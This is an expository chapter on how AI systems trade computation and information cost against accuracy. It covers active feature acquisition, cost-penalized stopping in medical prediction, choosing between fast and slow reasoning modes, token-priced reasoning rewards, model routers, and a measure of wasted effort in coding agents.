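Psychologists can usually only estimate what a lookup costs a person, but the designer of an AI system can write the cost into the program. Designers do this to achieve selective complexity, which means using a costly input or a long calculation only when it is likely to change the outcome. For example, a diagnostic program might order an expensive scan only for patients whose blood tests leave the diagnosis uncertain. To decide when to order the scan, the program can calculate the scan's value of information, follow a learned policy that approximates this value, or apply a fixed rule, as a person using take-the-best does.

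### Classifiers that buy features

Machine-learning researchers call a cue a feature, and they call the problem of deciding which features to buy for each case active feature acquisition. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, compared the main methods on shared data sets. The goal is to find a buying policy and a predictor that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_S),y\big)+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}c_i\Big].$$

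- $S$ is the set of features that the program buys for this case, and $x_S$ contains their values.
- $f(x_S)$ is the prediction, $y$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the loss from any difference between them.
- $c_i$ is the price of feature $i$, and $\alpha$ converts prices into units of loss.

If the program acquires one feature at a time and can stop after any of them, its problem is the same metalevel decision process, with medical tests or sensor readings as the lookups. Its training data normally contain every feature of every past case, so the program can learn what each lookup would have revealed, which is knowledge Simon thought people lacked.

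Some designers also set a spending limit for each case. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) proves that the best policy without such a limit predicts at least as well as the best policy with one when both spend the same on average. The policy without a limit can save money on easy cases and spend it on hard ones.

Many programs calculate an explicit value for each feature, based on mutual information. This is the expected fall in entropy about the answer:

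$$I(y;x_a\mid x_S)=H(y\mid x_S)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(y\mid x_S,x_a)\big].$$

The one-step methods that Schütz and colleagues tested choose the feature with the most information per unit of cost. In *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, Bingham (2026) analyses a program that instead scores each feature by its information minus $\lambda c_a$, where $\lambda$ has the same role as $\alpha$. The program stops when no feature has a positive score.

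Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the right answer. If its probabilities are accurate, the mutual information equals the expected fall in this loss, so the program calculates a one-step value of information and subtracts the cost.

This loss rewards confidence as well as correct answers. Once the exposition cue has favoured Essen over Bremen, the prediction will be "Essen" whatever the football cue shows, so reading the football cue doesn't help someone who gains only from a correct answer. But reading it lowers the entropy from .30 to an average of .19 (using natural logarithms), so Bingham's program would read it whenever $\lambda c_a$ was below .11.

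Rewarding confidence also has an advantage. Once the car buyer has the mechanic's opinion, the taxi driver's opinion has a one-step value of zero, but it still reduces entropy. A program that uses mutual information may therefore buy it and then consult the neighbour, whose opinion can now change the choice. Bingham proves that mutual information has diminishing returns when features are independent given the answer, as the advisers' opinions are, but the probability of a correct choice doesn't have this property even then.

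Reinforcement-learning methods don't need this calculation. The program tries different purchases on the training cases, pays for each one, and receives a reward that depends on its final prediction. It gradually learns to make the purchases that lead to higher total rewards. The learned policy should, in principle, take account of what later purchases will add.

### Does it help to look further ahead?

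Schütz and colleagues built an artificial task in which looking ahead is essential. One feature, the context, shows which of several blocks of ten features is informative in each case. The context alone gives no information about the answer, so its one-step value is zero, like that of the first coin in the two-coin problem. With three blocks and no noise, a program that looks only one step ahead needs 5.69 features on average to find the answer, while the best policy looks up the context first and needs only 3.25. With five blocks, the one-step program needs 8.94 on average and the best policy still needs 3.25.

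This policy was hard to learn. One reinforcement-learning program regularly acquired the context feature, but not always first, and another never acquired it.

On real data, the one-step methods were often among the best, and they took much less time to train. AACO, a method that looks for groups of features that are informative together, did clearly better on pictures of clothing and on data from a clinical trial. When every case had the same budget, one fixed set of features was among the best choices for predicting diabetes, responses to bank marketing and deaths in intensive care. In those tasks, choosing features separately for each case added little, so the program could permanently exclude most features.

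Two newer methods try to make learning more reliable. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani treat each purchase as a matter of degree when they calculate how to improve the policy. The final loss then changes smoothly with every earlier purchase, so they can calculate directly which changes would reduce it. They compared their method with seven others on 12 data sets. It beat one-step methods when some features were useful only in combination with later ones, and it was competitive otherwise.

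Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, work backwards from the last purchase, as Simon's calculating house seller does. One neural network learns to predict the loss after one more purchase. A second network uses those predictions to estimate the loss when two purchases remain, and so on. They compared this policy with one that uses only the first network at every step. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the longer view added:

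| Features bought | Clothing images (20 pixels available) | Particle-physics data (50 features available) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | +10.2 | −1.0 |
| 8 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| 12 | +0.9 | not tested |
| 16 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

With four pixels, accuracy on the clothing images rose from 39.6% to 49.8%. However, the one-step policy was a weak baseline there, averaging 52.6% accuracy over the five budgets, compared with 52.4% for acquiring pixels in random order. On the particle data, looking ahead reduced accuracy at small budgets. Feng and colleagues point out that errors can build up as each network learns from the previous one's estimates. Every feature used the same amount of the budget and the program always used its whole budget, so these results are about which features to acquire, not when to stop.

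### Savings from stopping early

Bingham's experiments include both prices and early stopping. The first data set is for diagnosing kidney disease, where all the tests together cost $25, and the second is for predicting deaths in intensive care, where they cost $74. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, it combines the share of true cases the program finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. It then averages the results over the classes.

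| Policy | Kidney disease: score | Spending | Intensive care: score | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information minus cost, with stopping | .966 | $12.41 | .625 | $22.10 |
| Information only | .971 | $18.89 | .630 | $39.34 |
| Buy everything | .974 | $25.00 | .671 | $74.00 |

For kidney disease, the program reached almost the full score at half the price. In intensive care, it saved $52 per patient but lost .046 of the score, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong prediction. The choice of test matters a great deal when the budget is small. With only $5 to spend on tests for kidney disease, the program scored .903, compared with .688 for buying tests in random order.

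A larger experiment used 202,971 hospital admissions, 21 possible conditions and Medicare prices. Buying every test would cost $408.80 per admission. With a limit of $30, the program spent an average of $27.07 and named the right condition 26.5% of the time, which is well above chance but far from clinically useful. The program could buy any test that doctors had ordered during the stay, including tests that would not have been available when the diagnosis was needed. In a separate set of admissions, with only tests from the first 12 hours available, it still scored highest of four methods (.188, against .170 for the runner-up) and spent the least.

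To find out what saves the money, Bingham changed one part of the program at a time for 2,000 of the patients:

| Order of tests | Stopping rule | Score | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information first | When the budget runs out | .194 | $29.05 |
| Information minus cost | When the budget runs out | .190 | $28.52 |
| Information minus cost | When no test is worth its price | .176 | $20.31 |
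| Information minus cost | When the program is confident enough | .189 | $28.53 |

Taking prices into account when ordering the tests made almost no difference. The savings came from stopping, which cut spending by 29% and the score by 7%. Bingham's deployed system uses the last rule. Like the bettors in Hausmann and Läge's horse races, it stops when it reaches a certain level of confidence, and it keeps buying tests even after none is worth its price by the one-step calculation.

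The results also depend heavily on $\lambda$. In the same kind of evaluation, doubling it from .005 to .01 lowered spending from $20.32 to $9.38 and the score from .176 to .128. At .05 the program bought nothing. Seven of the nine established methods that Bingham used for comparison also stopped early in at least 87.5% of cases, and most of them bought less than one test per patient on average. Bingham didn't tune them for these prices, so these results are weak evidence of how well they could perform. But they show how easily a cost term can make a program buy too little information. Each test may reveal so little about 21 conditions that none is worth its price alone, even if several together would be.

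To test how often one-step buying fails in this way, Bingham compared the one-step program with the best fixed set of features in 600 small artificial problems with unequal prices. The program did as well as the best fixed set in 97.3% of them. Dividing the information by the price, instead of subtracting the price, led to the same purchases every time. But a policy that chooses each feature in light of earlier results could do better than any fixed set, so the 97.3% overstates how close one-step buying comes to the optimum.

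### Why a few modes of thinking can be better than many

A program can also choose how much computation to spend on the information it already has. Instead of working out the ideal amount for each problem, it can choose from a few ready-made modes. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) asked in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* how many such modes, or cognitive systems, a decision maker should have. They analysed a single choice between two options and a planning problem with several steps. In both, the best number depended on how much the problems varied and how much computation it took to decide which system to use.

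A simple example shows how these two factors interact. Suppose three kinds of problem are equally common and need 1, 4 and 9 units of computation. A system that does too little computation gets the answer wrong, and errors are so serious that the decision maker always picks a system that does enough. Each available system beyond the first adds $s$ units to the effort of choosing a system.

| Available systems | Average computation | Average total cost |
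|---|---|---|
| 9 units | 9 | 9 |
| 4 and 9 units | 5.67 | 5.67 + $s$ |
| 1, 4 and 9 units | 4.67 | 4.67 + 2$s$ |

Three systems are best if $s$ is below 1, two if it is between 1 and 3.33, and one if it is above 3.33. If every problem needed 4 units, a second system would be useless no matter how easy it was to choose.

Milli and colleagues found that when having two systems is optimal, one is fast and makes more errors while the other is slow and accurate, which matches how dual-process theories in psychology describe human thinking. In a later article, *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) add that in a plausible range of conditions the fast system should not deliberate at all. A quick heuristic can then be part of the best design, provided the decision maker also has a slower method and a way of telling when to use it that takes little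 computation.

### When to switch to slow reasoning

Many AI products offer a similar choice between a quick default mode and a slower "reasoning" mode. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out when a user should pay for the slower mode. "Jagged" means that an AI system can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same.

Let $v$ be the expected squared error of the quick answer to a particular task. Using the quick answer is worth $1-v/q$, where $q$ is smaller when more is at stake, and not using the AI at all is worth 0. Reasoning costs $\kappa$ and adds an independent estimate of the answer whose own error is $r$. Combining the two estimates reduces the expected squared error to

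$$v_T=\frac{v\,r}{v+r}.$$

However bad the quick answer was, the error after reasoning is never more than $r$. The net gain from reasoning is therefore

$$\frac{v-v_T}{q}-\kappa=\frac{v^2}{q(v+r)}-\kappa,$$

which rises with $v$ and reaches zero at

$$v_L=\frac{\kappa q+\sqrt{\kappa^2q^2+4\kappa q r}}{2}.$$

The user should take the quick answer when $v$ is below $v_L$ and pay for reasoning when it is above. If $r$ is larger than $(1-\kappa)q$, there is also an upper limit, beyond which even the reasoned answer is too unreliable to use:

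$$v_H=\frac{(1-\kappa)\,q\,r}{r-(1-\kappa)\,q}.$$

(If $\kappa$ is above $q/(q+r)$, reasoning is never worthwhile.) This is a value-of-information calculation for a single lookup, with the slow answer as the cue.

For example, let $q$ be 1, $\kappa$ be .1 and $r$ be 2. The user should switch to reasoning when $v$ is above .50 and give up on the AI when $v$ is above 1.64. If the stakes double, so that $q$ is .5, these limits fall to .34 and .58, so the user should start reasoning sooner and give up much sooner.

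A user who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones has to adopt one policy for all of them. The next table shows what this costs if three kinds of task are equally common, using the original numbers:

| Error of the quick answer ($v$) | Quick answer | Reasoning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | .800 | .718 | Quick answer |
| 1 | 0 | .233 | Reasoning |
| 3 | −2.000 | −.300 | Neither |
| **Average payoff** | −.400 | .217 | .344 |

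The best single policy is to use reasoning for everything, which earns .217 per task. Choosing task by task earns .344, so the ability to choose is worth .127. Gans proves that this value is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the best choice differs between tasks. As in Good's theorem, the proof assumes that the user learns $v$ without effort. If judging each task took more than .127 worth of effort, the user would do better to always use reasoning.

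Gans also argues that benchmarks can understate the value of reasoning, using the example of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark with one question per topic gives too little weight to the large areas where an AI system's knowledge is poor and reasoning helps most.

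The model is purely theoretical, and two of its assumptions are too favorable to reasoning. It treats the slow answer as independent evidence, although a language model's reasoning usually builds on its first guess. It also implies that reasoning never increases error, but in Bogdan's experiment, instructions to reason lowered scores on undecidable questions.

### How language models set their reasoning effort

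A designer can train a language model to make this trade-off by charging it for each token, the word or piece of a word in which it writes. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method of this kind that De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024. For a question $x$ with the right answer $y$, a piece of written reasoning $z$ earns the reward

$$R=\ln p(y\mid z,x)-\ln p(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z),$$

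where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and $\gamma$ is the price of each.

Suppose $\gamma$ is .001. Reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from .50 to .90 gains .588, so it is worth up to 588 tokens. Going from .90 to .95 gains .054, so it is worth only 54. As with mutual information, extra confidence counts as a gain even if it doesn't change the model's answer.

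The designer can calculate this reward only during training, because it depends on the right answer. After training, the model relies on a learned policy that approximates the value of more reasoning without calculating it for each question. According to Oh and Gobet, models trained this way wrote shorter reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning for hard ones.

But more tokens don't always make up for a bad start. Oh and Gobet cite Luo and colleagues, who found that models that begin with a poor approach seldom recover and lose nearly 20% in performance. They propose that a model should estimate a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before it starts writing. People in the Mouselab task seem to do something similar, but Oh and Gobet haven't tested the idea on a language model.

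Another approach is to leave the model alone and put a separate program, called a router, in front of it. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, review several recent examples:

- Some routers send each question to either a cheap model or an expensive one.
- Ares sets the level of reasoning effort for each step of an agent's work. Its developers report up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.
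- BoundaryRouter decides whether a language model can answer directly or needs to work as an agent, with tools and several steps.
- Select-then-Solve picks a style of reasoning for each task. Its developers found that no single style was best for everything.

A router chooses among a few models, like a decision maker choosing among a few cognitive systems. If it learns from past cases how well each model does, it estimates the value of using the more expensive one, much as people do in Lieder and Griffiths's theory of strategy selection. But most routers choose only once, before any model starts work, so they can't switch models after sending a question to the cheaper one by mistake, and the answer is worse.

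Agents can also follow rules written by their designers. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a household assistant built on simple heuristics in Gigerenzer's tradition. If a user asks for "a fruit" and the kitchen contains apples, oranges and bananas, the assistant scores the candidates by how well they fit the request, the recent conversation and the user's habits. It asks the user only if the request remains unclear. The user's answer is a costly cue because frequent questions are tiresome, but the assistant limits its questions with this built-in rule instead of calculating what each answer would be worth. In a simulated home, the assistant consistently did better than systems based on language models alone.

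### Measuring wasted effort

Yin and Feng begin with an agent that had to replace one icon on a personal website with another. This is a two-line edit, but the agent spent several minutes rereading files it had seen before. To measure such waste, they define the Agent Cognitive Redundancy Ratio as

$$\text{ACRR}=\frac{C_{\text{act}}-C_{\min}}{C_{\min}},$$

where $C_{\text{act}}$ is what the agent spent and $C_{\min}$ is the lowest cost at which the task can be done reliably. Cost combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read. A ratio of 0 means no waste, and a ratio of 4 means that the agent spent five times what was necessary.

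They also propose a method called E3, for "estimate, execute, expand". The agent estimates how much of the project the task involves from the wording of the request and, if necessary, one quick search. It makes the edit based on that estimate and checks the result. If the check fails, the agent widens its search by one level and tries again.

E3 is a fixed rule that, like take-the-best, ignores costs when deciding when to stop, but a cost-benefit calculation can still justify it. Suppose a narrow search costs 1 and works with probability $p$, while a full search costs 10 and always works. Trying the narrow search first costs $1+10(1-p)$ on average, which is less than 10 whenever $p$ is above .10. An agent that can reliably detect failure should therefore try the narrow search first unless it is nearly certain that search will fail.

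Yin and Feng first tested the method in a simulator with 121 editing tasks, in which no language model took part:

| Policy | Tasks solved | Mean cost | Mean ACRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file first | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Fixed loop of searching, editing and testing | 67% | 17.2 | 1.29 (solved tasks only) |
| Read more when the search finds more | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
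| Cheapest possible | 100% | 11.7 | 0 |

E3 cost 85% less than reading everything, a deliberate worst case, and 16% less than the adaptive policy in the third row. On the hardest tasks, which involved the whole project, the adaptive policy cost less than E3 because E3 often started too small and had to try again.

The check was essential. Without the option to expand, E3 solved only 85% of the tasks. When Yin and Feng reworded the requests so that the agent's guesses were right 67% of the time instead of 85%, E3 with the option to expand still solved every task, and its mean cost rose by only 9%. In work without a reliable check, such as writing a legal opinion, an agent might never find out that it had started too small.

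Even the best possible policy would usually have a ratio above zero, because the minimum cost is calculated for an agent that already knows which files matter, and a real agent has to incur some cost to find out. The ratio also can't measure insufficient effort, because it covers only tasks that the agent solved. The fixed loop, for example, has a fairly low ratio although it failed every one of the hardest tasks.

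To see whether a real model wastes effort too, Yin and Feng gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, five tasks in an open-source software library. They ran each task three times with each of three instructions: to read everything first, to work in an ordinary loop of reasoning and acting, or to follow E3. The average numbers of tokens were:

| Task | Read everything first | Ordinary loop | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
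| Change the version number | 4,708 | 4,542 | 4,121 |
| Change the supported specification | 4,682 | 4,577 | 5,356 |
| Rename a decoder class | 99,555 | 116,406 | 76,058 |
| Rename an encoder class | 35,228 | 34,000 | 45,991 |
| Rename the base class | 348,884 | 259,866 | 270,990 |
| **Share of runs that succeeded** | 80% | 100% | 93% |

E3 used 18% fewer tokens than the thorough instruction and 4% fewer than the ordinary loop. The 4% difference comes entirely from the decoder task, and E3 used more tokens than the loop on three of the five tasks. It failed once, because of the provider's limit on tokens per minute. The model also wasted much less than the simulated worst case. Even when told to read everything, it opened only one to four of the library's ten files.

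When given the thorough instruction, the agent failed in all three attempts to rename the base class. One run hit the provider's token limit, and the other two ended when the agent ran out of steps or made a wrong edit. The ordinary loop succeeded all three times and used about a quarter fewer tokens.
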